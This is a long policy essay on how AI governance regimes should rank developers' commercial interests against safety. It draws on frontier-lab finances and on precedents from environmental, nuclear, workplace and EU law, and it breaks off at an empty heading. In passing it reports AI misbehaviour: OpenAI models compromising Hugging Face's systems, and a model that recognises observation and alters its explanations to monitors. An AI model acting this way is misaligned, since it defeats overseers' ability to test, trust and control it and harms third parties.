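# How commercial interests should be weighted against safety objectives in AI governance regimes

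## What is being ranked, and at what level

AI governance is the set of laws, official practices and company policies that decide how people may build and release AI systems. Much of it concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. These companies earn money by releasing models, but regulators and sometimes the companies' own managers have reasons to hold a model back, because someone might use it to attack a computer network or people might lose control of it. A governing body's safety objective is the protective aim it exists to pursue, such as preventing deaths or large-scale harm, and this aim eventually conflicts with a company's interest in making money.

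A ranking rule determines whether commercial interests or safety objectives prevail. Legislators may write it into an act, or officials may follow it as an unwritten habit. It can give safety outright priority or require decision-makers to consider cost among other factors. Anyone drafting or judging such a rule first needs to know exactly what competes with safety, and debate about AI is imprecise on this point.

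### Revenue, viability, user benefit and industrial policy

Words like "innovation" and "economic impact" cover at least four separate things. The first is a firm's commercial interests, meaning its revenue, profit and market position. The second is its commercial viability, meaning its ability to cover its costs and stay in business. The third is any benefit its product brings to users or the wider economy, of which the firm captures only part in what it charges. The fourth is any wish a government has to promote the industry for reasons of its own, such as staying ahead of another country.

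OpenAI's GPT-6.2, released late in 2026, shows that these can differ. The model sold poorly. According to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, OpenAI ended November with $50 billion in annualized revenue, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook. Yet the company said it had finished the third quarter with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) relays estimates from the news site The Information that OpenAI will burn about $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. If OpenAI can spend the whole balance, those estimates leave it with roughly $80 billion at the end of 2027.

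Suppose a regulator had held GPT-6.2 back for three months. OpenAI would have lost little revenue, since the release hardly moved sales, and its survival would not have been at risk. Users would have lost three months of whatever the model does better than its predecessor, which is a real loss even if they were not paying more for it. The United States would have lost some time in its race with China, where a model that sells badly counts as much as an equally capable one that sells well. A company lawyer could have fairly objected that the delay hurt users, but would have been wrong to say that it threatened the firm's existence.

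How much revenue a delay would lose depends heavily on the model. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, so delaying that launch by three months would have been expensive. The four considerations are still separate, and OpenAI's management treats them that way. NTV, citing American press reports, writes that in December the company told staff to prioritize projects that earn money soon over enlarging the user base. An official required by statute to consider "economic factors" can take all four considerations into account but has no guidance on which of them deserves weight.

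### How much money is at stake

Anthropic's accounts give the clearest picture because the company filed a Form S-1, the registration document for a US public share offering, on October 26, 2026, and amended it on November 2. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) provides the annual figures below, and CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) provides the nine-month figures. US securities rules require audited annual accounts in such a filing but allow unaudited interim ones, so the last row is probably unaudited.

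| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04bn | $0.55bn | $1.53bn |
| 2024 | $0.39bn | $2.98bn | $8.31bn |
| 2025 | $4.59bn | $8.06bn | $41.97bn |
| January–September 2026 (unaudited) | $33.24bn | $1.26bn | $104.04bn |

Anthropic's net loss is a misleading guide to its viability. About $94 billion of the 2026 figure is a non-cash accounting charge on convertible notes and similar instruments, which grew because the company's valuation grew. The operating result is a much better guide, and by that measure Anthropic is close to breaking even. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

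Anthropic's spending commitments are a more serious concern. It has signed purchase and lease contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower-than-expected growth could strain its liquidity and raise the risk of default. On these numbers, Anthropic looks able to afford a delay of a few months but might not be able to afford one of several years.

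On November 19, Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial offering on record. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the company's value at that price at about $1.1 trillion based on outstanding shares, or about $1.5 trillion counting employees' options and similar claims as shares. Trading opened at $111.50, which raised the second figure to about $2 trillion.

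OpenAI has published no comparable filing. It filed confidentially for an offering in June 2026, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* (2026), and now plans to list in 2027. Its latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion. All its revenue figures are unaudited, and the $50 billion is partly a projection, because the company extrapolates recent usage over a year and adds revenue from active subscriptions. Press reports put its actual third-quarter revenue at about $10 billion, about $7 billion less than Anthropic's.

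### Three levels of ranking

Legislatures and treaty-makers rank commercial interests against safety in the text of a law or agreement. Below them, a regulator sets a ranking in practice through the evidence it accepts, the cases it pursues and the deadlines it lets pass. The company sets a third in its release policy and, less visibly, through who sits on its board and what its managers reward.

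These rankings need not agree, and a strict one can fail because of a lax one elsewhere. A law might forbid the release of any model until its developer has shown it to be safe. But if the agency's staff cannot run their own tests and accept the developer's summary as proof, the developer's own policy determines in practice when the model is released. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them, conduct adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and report serious incidents. How much weight that duty carries against a launch date depends on what officials will accept as an adequate evaluation.

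Delaware's public benefit corporation law leaves the ranking open. Anthropic is incorporated under this law, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must therefore balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The duty to balance these does not determine which a director should put first when a profitable model looks dangerous.

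The people who control the company have to fill that gap. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and that it "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This promise lasts as long as the people in charge want to keep it. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board, though the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule it. Public shareholders have no effective say, which protects the promise from investors who want a faster launch but also leaves outsiders with no means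 of enforcing it.

Company-level rankings can also shift without a change to the safety policy. In the same December memo, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff that most projects should aim to pay off within about six months and reminded them that a public company would face closer scrutiny of its business metrics. NTV's account doesn't mention safety research, so it would be a guess to say that the instruction covers it. But such a rule tends to limit research with a distant or uncertain payoff.

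### Why the conflict is sharp for frontier AI

Amodei has argued that there is little conflict between commercial interests and safety. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports him as saying that businesses want models they can understand and control, so building safe AI brings commercial success. The argument has some merit, since a company whose model wrecks a customer's database will lose the customer. But it covers only harm to customers, and the worst harms that people fear from frontier AI would fall on others.

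If an attacker uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the patients have no contract with the developer and cannot take their business elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI's models compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. Economists call such harms externalities because the firm that causes them bears none of the loss, or only part of it through lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages of its IPO filing to risks, including catastrophic ones. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes many passages in which the company describes a danger to the public and then warns that it "could adversely affect our business". This framing is to be expected, since a prospectus exists to inform investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800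 words on AI’s risks to investors*, sensibly concludes that AI needs a second prospectus for everyone else.

A developer that slows down out of caution risks losing its lead to competitors. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that the leading closed American models were just over four months ahead of open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. On that estimate, if a leading developer stopped improving its models for six months, free alternatives would catch up. Developers plainly feel this pressure. In September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, but thezvi concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own. This is compatible with Amodei's promise on listing day, which concerned checks on Anthropic's own systems. But it means a company may sincerely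 want the industry to slow down while continuing to compete at full speed.

Most of the evidence about a model's safety comes from its developer, which trains the model, runs most of the tests and knows what went wrong in them. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported that misaligned outcomes in one of its internal safety benchmarks had fallen to 3.4%, from 18.8% for an earlier model. It also reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and that the model had begun to recognize when testers were watching it and to alter its explanations. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the unfavorable results too, but a regulator who wanted to stop the release would still have had to rely largely on evidence from the company that stood to profit from it.

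### The two opening positions

The case for putting safety first rests on irreversibility. If a regulator delays a harmless model, the company can release it later and recover most of the lost revenue and usefulness. If a regulator lets through a model that escapes human control, the mistake may be impossible to correct. The rule should therefore lean towards delay. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes Amodei's September essay, which makes a version of this argument. Amodei argues that even an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

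This is a strong argument about a particular class of harms. Most release decisions concern lesser harms, such as fraud or bad advice. These are serious, but a company can often limit them by changing or withdrawing the model. Delay also causes irreversible harm. Amodei has spoken of losing his father to a disease that later became curable. If AI does speed up medical research, some people will die during any pause who would otherwise have lived.

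On the opposing view, growth and competition are public goods in their own right. An official whose only task is safety will answer for an accident but not for a treatment that arrives three years late, because nobody will know it was delayed. She will therefore tend to block too much. She may also protect the leading companies, since large firms can afford elaborate safety requirements that small ones often cannot. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, told Tom's Hardware that governments should not let the leading companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American developers began calling for a slower pace just as cheaper Chinese models were undercutting them.

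Both accept that the companies' worries about safety are genuine. Von Thun objects to who writes the rules, and that objection does little to support giving safety less weight. The claims about cures and productivity come largely from the firms selling the product, which is a reason to discount them somewhat, but not entirely.

The economist Gan (2026) also puts both concerns into a single calculation in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In his model, a developer divides its computing power among serving customers, improving its models and safety research. Catastrophe is a permanent (or "absorbing") loss of human control. The regulator makes catastrophe as unlikely as possible within two limits: customers may lose only so much service, and no new capability may arrive more than twelve months late, because a rival could overtake. The regulator's problem gives weight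 to the benefit to users, but the developer's profit has no weight of its own.

In Gan's model, if customers give up services worth about two months of use and the extra safety research is concentrated early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a more hopeful starting assumption. Gan says the starting probabilities are judgments, so the results show how the trade-off behaves but don't measure the danger. He also asks whether the computing power for safety should come from customers or from work on more capable models. One frontier developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its computing expenditure went to uses other than serving paying customers. At that level, in his model, slowing the capability work harms users less than cutting their service.

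## Rules that put safety ahead of commercial interests

The regulator in Gan's model gives a developer's profit no weight of its own. Legislatures have imposed rules of that kind, and several milder ones, on power stations, factories, mines and pesticide makers. Judges have had to decide how far each rule extends. The five main forms range from a complete ban on considering cost to a general declaration that health comes first. All are stronger than a duty to consider commercial interests, but all leave a firm some room to make financial arguments.

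### Excluding cost altogether

The strictest rule is in the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution. Section 109(b)(1) directs the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits for common pollutants that are "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". The section doesn't mention cost. When the EPA tightened its limits for ozone and airborne particles in 1997, trucking companies, other businesses and the states of Michigan, Ohio and West Virginia sued, arguing that the agency should have considered the cost of the new limits.

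In *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument that the EPA should consider cost when setting national air quality standards under the Clean Air Act. Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out that Congress had told the EPA to consider cost in many other parts of the Act, and was unlikely to have granted so important a power here through words as modest as "adequate" and "requisite". Justice Stephen Breyer would normally read a law's silence about cost as permission to consider it, but he agreed with the result because of this Act's history and structure. Anyone who wants an AI law to exclude cost should therefore write the exclusion into the text, because judges may interpret silence differently.

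The companies' best argument was that a very strict limit could itself harm health, because it could close whole industries and poverty makes people ill. Scalia accepted that this was "unquestionably true". But Congress had commissioned studies of the economic impact before it passed the 1970 law, and had dealt with the problem elsewhere in the text, for example by letting the EPA waive a deadline for a plant whose continued operation was essential to public health. AI companies similarly argue that delay causes deaths by postponing cures. A legislature that finds this persuasive could write a narrow exemption for medical uses and still set the safety limit without considering cost.

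A company may also contest the science. Breyer explained that the EPA may consider how severe a pollutant's effects are, how many people it affects, how uncertain the estimates are, and whether a limit would do more harm to health than it prevents. Ground-level ozone, for instance, may help prevent skin cancer and cataracts, and the agency could weigh the loss of that protection against the benefits of cleaner air.

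The rule is weakest where health evidence alone can't determine where to set a limit. The companies argued that ozone and particles do some harm at any concentration above zero. If so, a lower limit is always somewhat healthier. The EPA doesn't set its limits at zero, and the companies suspected that it was considering cost in private. Scalia replied that proof of this would be grounds for striking down the limit. Such proof would be very hard to get, because an official can nearly always find a health reason for choosing one limit over a slightly different one.

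Governments can also consider cost openly once the limit is in force, so the Act appears to postpone arguments about money rather than prevent them. States write the plans for meeting the limit, and they may choose the cheapest methods and exempt struggling firms. An area normally has five years to comply, but the EPA may allow ten after considering feasibility, and can then add two one-year extensions. Congress can also allow more time, as it did in 1981 when it let the EPA give steelmakers up to three more years.

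That objection is partly right, but a company can plead hardship only after the EPA has published the limit, and it can then ask only for more time to meet it. Companies and their allies also tend to overestimate costs, because they can't foresee new technology. Breyer recalled that a senator had warned in 1970 that a required 90% cut in car emissions could destroy the automobile industry. Engineers then developed the catalytic converter, which greatly reduced emissions without the economic catastrophe some had feared.

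This defense of the Act applies only partly to AI. Residents of a polluted city keep breathing dirty air until the deadline, and some fall ill. A model sold under a similar extension could do irreversible damage before it met the standard. An AI law that excludes cost therefore also needs a release gate, which bars developers from deploying a model until it has passed a required review. The law should not grant extensions that allow a model to be sold before it passes.

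### A safety floor, with cost above it

The Atomic Energy Act bars the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, from considering cost when it sets the minimum level of safety, but not when it decides whether to require more. Section 182(a) requires the NRC to ensure "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public", and Section 161 separately allows it to order further measures that reduce danger to life or property. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, read the two sections together and held that the NRC must define and enforce adequate protection regardless of cost. The NRC may choose whether to order improvements beyond that level, and may use cost-benefit analysis to decide, ordering them only if the monetary value of their benefits exceeds their costs.

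The dispute was about when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) should require owners of already licensed reactors to add new safety features as engineering improves, which the industry calls backfitting. The commission that investigated the 1979 Three Mile Island accident complained that the 1970 backfitting rule hadn't required the NRC to examine older plants systematically. In 1985, the head of an NRC task force complained that past backfitting had cost consumers billions of dollars and might sometimes have made plants less safe.

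The NRC replaced the rule that year with a new version, 10 CFR 50.109, which required a backfit (a change to an existing plant) only if it substantially increased safety and the increase justified the cost. The rule made exceptions for backfits needed for adequate protection, but the NRC's lawyers told the court that the agency would weigh the costs to plant owners before it redefined adequate protection more strictly. The court struck down the whole rule. If an agency considers cost when it sets the minimum safety standard, that standard depends on cost, however strictly inspectors enforce it.

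The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988. According to the NRC, the amended rule does not allow economic cost to be considered in ensuring, defining or redefining adequate protection, or in making plants comply with existing requirements. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, brought a second challenge in the D.C. Circuit, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*. It lost because the NRC had cleared up the ambiguities of the 1985 rule, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's case summary, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

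A plant owner can still argue that its reactor already meets the minimum safety level, so any further change has to pass the cost test. It can also propose a cheaper way to reach the same level of protection. But it can't argue that it can't afford a change or point to money it has already spent. In ruling out past spending, the D.C. Circuit drew on a 1961 Supreme Court decision about a company that was building a reactor before it had a license to operate one. The justices said the company was building at its own risk and that "all its funds may go for naught". Frontier AI developers also spend heavily on training before anyone can test the finished model. Unless an AI law includes the same principle, that spending will weigh in favor of release in every release decision.

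The public's need for a product doesn't excuse it from meeting the minimum safety standard either. Nuclear regulators wrote in 1973 that "a specific nuclear power facility is no safer because it is needed". An equivalent AI rule would disregard the model's benefit to users and the government's wish to stay ahead of China, as well as the developer's profit, as long as the model fell below the minimum standard.

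The weak point is the word "adequate", which Congress didn't define. The court accepted that it allows some risk. An agency under pressure from industry can set the standard so low that nearly every useful improvement exceeds it and has to pass the cost test. Procedures can also favor industry. Under the NRC's 1986 internal manual, a plant owner could appeal whenever staff decided that the cost test didn't apply, but the public could not comment at any stage. The court threw out that part of the manual along with the rule.

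Staff may also disagree about where a measure belongs. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that people within the NRC continued to disagree about what counted as a backfit. Staff had required utilities to accept changes as a condition of approval without analyzing costs and benefits in detail, and the changes did not always improve safety. An unclear boundary can therefore waste money as well as weaken protection.

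### Protecting the industry but not each firm

Under a feasibility limit, an industry must provide all the protection it can technically achieve and can afford without being destroyed. The leading example is section 6(b)(5) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which covers toxic materials and harmful physical agents in American workplaces. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must set the standard that best ensures that no worker suffers material damage to health, "to the extent feasible". Congress added those words after Senator Peter Dominick warned that an earlier draft could close every business in the country.

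The test case was OSHA's 1978 limit on cotton dust in yarn production, set at 200 micrograms per cubic meter of air. Cotton dust causes byssinosis, or brown lung, and at least 35,000 current and former mill workers, about one in twelve, had its most disabling form. The industry argued that OSHA first had to show a reasonable relationship between costs and benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *American Textile Mfrs. Inst. v. Donovan* (1981). Justice William Brennan wrote that "feasible" means "capable of being done" and that Congress itself had placed workers' health above every consideration except those that made protecting it unachievable. If cost-benefit analysis supported a limit of 1,000 micrograms but the lowest feasible limit was 500, OSHA would have to choose 500.

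Because this ranking was in a statute, it was much harder for a new administration to change than an OSHA policy would have been. President Reagan took office while the case was before the Court, and The Christian Science Monitor's *High court bucks Reagan policy in cotton-dust ruling* reports that he asked for more time while his administration considered a cost-benefit test, but the justices went ahead. The Environmental Law Reporter (1981) concluded that the ruling raised serious doubts about the administration's plan to base safety standards on cost-benefit analysis.

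The feasibility limit protects the commercial viability of the industry as a whole, but not the survival of any single company. OSHA had found that some marginal mills might close but that the industry would remain profitable and competitive, and the Court accepted this as sufficient. The Court did not decide whether a standard that threatened the whole industry's long-term profitability could ever be feasible.

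The D.C. Circuit had gone into more detail a year earlier in *United Steelworkers v. Marshall*, a case about lead in factory air. OSHA had proposed a limit of 100 micrograms per cubic meter but adopted 50, and the court upheld most of the standard, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's digest, *United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC v. Marshall* (1980). The opinion, published by Justia, allows a standard to bankrupt an employer that has lagged behind the rest of the industry in protecting workers. A standard is infeasible only if it threatens "massive dislocation" or the industry's existence. Judges should also ask whether it would destroy competition by leaving too few companies in business.

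The court also allowed OSHA to require a level that no plant has ever reached, provided the agency shows that companies acting vigorously and in good faith could develop the means to reach it. If that prediction proves wrong, OSHA can grant exceptions. A company that objects must show that the requirement threatens the whole industry or that nobody has conceived a workable method of meeting it.

Companies hold much of the evidence about what a safety rule would cost them. In the Cotton Dust case, OSHA took its figure for the mills' engineering costs, $543 million, from two industry witnesses. When a questioner at the hearing pressed one of them about his sources, he answered, "You can only take my word for the figures". He had also declined to estimate the cost of the strictest limits, which he considered impractical. The Christian Science Monitor gives the industry's public estimate as $2.5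 billion, nearly four times OSHA's total of $656.5 million. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the standard anyway, because the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires OSHA only to use "the best available evidence". An AI law should include the same wording, because otherwise a developer could defeat a requirement by keeping its accounts private.

Rules based on feasibility require only the protection an industry can provide, even if people still get hurt. OSHA's evidence suggested that 12.7% of workers would still develop some degree of byssinosis at the new cotton dust limit, compared with 25% at 500 micrograms. The study behind the lead standard predicted that about 29% of exposed workers would still have blood lead levels above OSHA's goal. Both standards were large improvements, and an employer can move a worker with early symptoms to another job. After a catastrophic AI failure, there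 may be no similar chance to limit the harm. If no developer knows how to keep a powerful model under control, a feasibility-based rule permits its release.

In frontier AI, it is also hard to separate a firm's interests from its industry's, because so few companies train the most capable models. If one of the two leading developers failed, the other might gain the dominance that the *Steelworkers* court wanted to avoid, so each could argue that the industry's survival depends on its own. Anthropic, which has huge computing commitments, could make that argument sincerely. A drafter can weaken the argument by defining the industry as everyone who develops or sells AI, so that the collapse of one heavily indebted company would not show that a safety requirement was infeasible.

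### Gross disproportion

British safety law allows cost to be weighed against risk but gives safety much more weight. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every road that miners travelled, unless they could prove that this was not "reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal interpreted that phrase in a 1949 personal-injury case, summarized by a British legal-advice charity in CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017). The owner must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and escapes liability only by proving that this sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, which must be insignificant by comparison.

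The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still uses this definition in its *ALARP "at a glance"*. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". Some duties use the wording "so far as is reasonably practicable" instead, and the HSE applies the same tests to both.

Suppose an AI developer could install a monitoring system for $5 million. It estimates that without the system there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that an attacker will use the model to cause $2 billion of damage, an expected loss of $2 million. The system would fail a cost-benefit analysis, but the British test would probably require it, since $5 million is more than $2 million but not grossly more. If the developer instead put the chance at 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would fall to $20,000. The system would then cost 250 times the expected loss, and the developer could leave it out. Whether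 the test requires the system for the same model therefore depends on the developer's guess about the risk.

Putting the burden of proof on the mine owner gives some protection against convenient guesses. The owner has to do the calculation and defend it, and the other side doesn't have to show that the precaution was worthwhile. This would suit AI well, because the developer holds most of the evidence about its own model. However, the burden has little effect unless someone with enough expertise challenges the estimate. An inspector who doubts a mine owner's figures can check how often similar roofs have collapsed, but there is no comparable record of AI disasters.

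A company can dispute the size of the risk, the cost of the precaution or how well it would work. It can also argue that the word "gross" doesn't belong in the test. *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article on the website of the British safety magazine SHP, points out that *Edwards* was not a criminal case and that it predates the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, under which the HSE prosecutes employers. This is a fair point, though the 1974 Act expressly requires the accused to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The burden of proof therefore doesn't rest on *Edwards* alone, but the heavy weighting towards safety is less secure. The HSE acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance and describes *Edwards* as the key case. If a court dropped "gross", the duty would shrink to something close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

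The gross disproportion test also assesses each precaution separately and sets no upper limit on the remaining risk. A mine could pass it and still be very dangerous if every useful precaution were prohibitively expensive. Legislators who adopt the test for AI therefore need a separate rule for models that remain too dangerous after the developer has taken every precaution it requires.

### A declaration that health comes first

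European Union law states most broadly that safety comes before commercial interests, but it constrains officials less than the rules above. In 2000 the European Commission ordered the withdrawal of several slimming drugs, and the manufacturers sued. In *Artegodan v Commission* (2002), the Court of First Instance, now the General Court, described the precautionary principle as a general principle of EU law. The principle requires authorities to act to prevent potential risks to health, safety and the environment, and to put those interests before economic ones. Solid evidence that raises reasonable doubt about a drug is enough, even without certainty.

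The manufacturers still won. The judges held that the Commission had no power to order the withdrawal and that, even if it had, it lacked the new data about the drugs needed to justify withdrawal, because experts had changed only the criteria for assessing them. The Court of Justice upheld the result on appeal, solely because the Commission lacked the power. Giving priority to health could not determine who was entitled to act or what evidence they needed.

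The EU's pesticide regulation, 1107/2009, contains a similar statement. Recital 24 provides that when authorities license a pesticide, protecting health and the environment "should take priority over the objective of improving plant production". This ranks health above the product's benefit to farming, which is harder to override than a manufacturer's profit. But a recital is an explanatory paragraph at the start of a law and creates no duty of its own. It helps judges interpret the articles, which contain the conditions for approval and an exemption for emergencies.

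In 2023 the Court of Justice cited the priority of health when it ruled that member states could not use an emergency exemption to allow seeds treated with insecticides that the EU had expressly banned. Companies have also won cases. In 2018 the General Court struck down most of the EU's restrictions on the insecticide fipronil because the Commission hadn't assessed their consequences before imposing them. A company can accept that health comes first and still argue that the danger is purely hypothetical, that a ban is disproportionate or that officials skipped a required step.

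A declaration like recital 24 would help a judge interpret an ambiguous clause in an AI law. It would be much less useful to an official who has to decide at short notice whether a developer may release a model, because it leaves open how strong the evidence of danger has to be.

### Matching the rule to the harm

The choice among these rules depends mainly on whether the harm is reversible and whether it can be estimated beforehand. Irreversible harm calls for a rule that allows no exceptions on financial grounds. When a harm is frequent and limited, regulators can consider cost, since they can learn from experience and tighten the requirements later. The AI examples below are suggestions, and a single model may need more than one rule.

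| Rule | Harm it suits | Possible use for AI | Does it need a measured risk level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of cost | Severe harm with good evidence about how exposure causes it | A maximum level of help with making biological weapons | Yes, or a test score that reliably tracks the risk |
| Safety floor, then cost | A few catastrophic failures alongside many lesser ones | Compulsory protection against theft or loss of control, with cost considered for further improvements | Not necessarily, because the floor can be a list of measures |
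| Feasibility limit | Widespread harm that known methods can reduce | Fraud and routine cyberattacks | Only enough to show that the risk is significant |
| Gross disproportion | Accidents with a known frequency and many possible precautions | AI agents that delete or corrupt customers' data | Yes, for each precaution |
| Stated precedence | Suspected harm on which evidence is still incomplete | Temporary restrictions after alarming test results | No, but officials need evidence of reasonable doubt |

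The gross disproportion test depends most on measurement, because each comparison needs a figure for the risk. No such figure exists for AI disasters. The misalignment rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra comes from the company's own benchmark, and nobody can convert it into a probability that the model will hurt someone. Rules that exclude cost have a similar problem. A legislature can forbid officials to consider cost, but they still have to choose a limit, and they would have little basis for choosing one test score over another without evidence linking scores to real harm.

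In a 1980 case about benzene, the Supreme Court's leading opinion required OSHA to find a significant risk before regulating. OSHA then stopped automatically setting the lowest feasible limit for carcinogens, according to the Court's later decision in the Cotton Dust case. An AI regulator held to the same requirement could use past incidents to show a significant risk of fraud. It would struggle to show a significant risk of losing control of an AI system, because that has never happened, and companies would challenge the finding in court.

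Regulators can set a safety floor without a numerical limit by defining adequate protection as a set of precautions. They might require a developer to show that outside testers failed to obtain weapons instructions from the model, that thieves could not easily copy it, and that staff could shut it down. A model could meet every requirement and still be dangerous in a way nobody had foreseen, so the requirements would need frequent revision. Even so, the floor is currently the most practical of the five rules for the gravest AI harms. It will work only if regulators can add requirements without first weighing the cost to developers, which the NRC's 1985 rule did not allow.

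## Treating commercial interests as one factor among several

Many laws are less strict than a safety floor. They require a regulator to protect the public and also to consider the cost to business, economic growth or an industry's competitiveness, but let the regulator decide how much each matters. The regulator must then treat commercial interests as one factor among several, but may decide against them.

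Treating commercial interests as one factor among several stops a company from claiming that financial hardship settles the matter. By itself it constrains regulators very little, because a regulator who has to consider revenue may still treat it as decisive. In the cases below, courts overturned decisions because an official had ignored a factor, explained a choice badly or failed to check a condition set by the law, but never because an official had given commercial interests too much weight.

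### What a duty to "have regard" requires

British statutes often create such a factor with the words "have regard to". The leading case on what those words require began in the early 1990s, when Tesco and a rival developer, Tarmac, each wanted to build a superstore at Witney, an Oxfordshire town with one bridge and severe traffic congestion. Tesco offered to pay the full £6.6 million cost of a new road and river crossing. A planning inspector recommended Tesco's site, but the Secretary of State for the Environment chose Tarmac's. He thought the connection between a new shop and the road was tenuous, and government policy discouraged developers from offering unrelated benefits in exchange for planning permission. Tesco sued, arguing that he had disregarded its offer when the law required him to have regard to all "material considerations".

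In *Tesco Stores Limited v. Secretary of State for the Environment and Others* (1995), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against Tesco and held that judges decide whether a consideration is relevant, while officials alone decide how much it counts. An official who wrongly ignores a relevant consideration must decide again. But Lord Hoffmann wrote that a planning authority may give such a consideration "whatever weight the planning authority thinks fit or no weight at all". A court will intervene only if the decision is irrational, which is very hard to prove. He accepted that this might make decisions less transparent, but thought it was justified because it left them to people who answer to voters.

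Two years later, the House of Lords repeated in *City of Edinburgh Council v Secretary of State for Scotland and Another* (1997) that only the decision-maker can decide how much weight to give each factor. A commentator in the Law Gazette, a magazine for English solicitors, had already read *Tesco* and another planning ruling from May 1995 as a firm sign that courts should be "extremely unwilling to interfere" in planning decisions. British judges look more closely when someone's life is at stake, so they might examine a decision about a dangerous AI model more closely than one about a supermarket, but they would still be reluctant to do the weighing themselves.

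A statutory duty to have regard to a factor sets no minimum or maximum weight for it. Suppose a statute told an AI regulator to have regard to public safety and to developers' revenue. The regulator could consider the revenue and give it no weight, or let it outweigh a serious danger. A court would probably uphold either decision unless the result was irrational, so a drafter who wants commercial interests to matter less has to limit their weight in the text.

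American courts demand a fuller explanation. In 1977 the federal government required carmakers to fit either airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically, which regulators expected to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In February 1981 a new Secretary of Transportation reopened the rule, citing changed economic circumstances, particularly the difficulties of the car industry. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) then scrapped it. By then manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and owners could easily detach most of those belts. The agency concluded that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might save very few people.

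The Supreme Court found this explanation inadequate. According to Justice Byron White's opinion in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983), a court must not substitute its judgment for the agency's, but the agency must examine the evidence and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. NHTSA had not considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags if the belts were useless because people would detach them. The Court didn't bar the agency from considering the industry's finances, and it didn't say how many lives would justify spending $1 billion.

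The ruling still had practical effects. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, the government later required automatic protection in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986. The 1977 rule would have started with large cars five years earlier.

The carmakers had also helped create the evidence against the rule by choosing the detachable belts that made the rule look pointless. An AI developer could similarly adopt the weakest safeguards a rule allows and then cite their failure as a reason to repeal the rule. A court that asks whether the regulator considered stronger safeguards has a good chance of catching this, even if it never questions how much weight the regulator gave to cost.

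### When ignoring cost is unlawful

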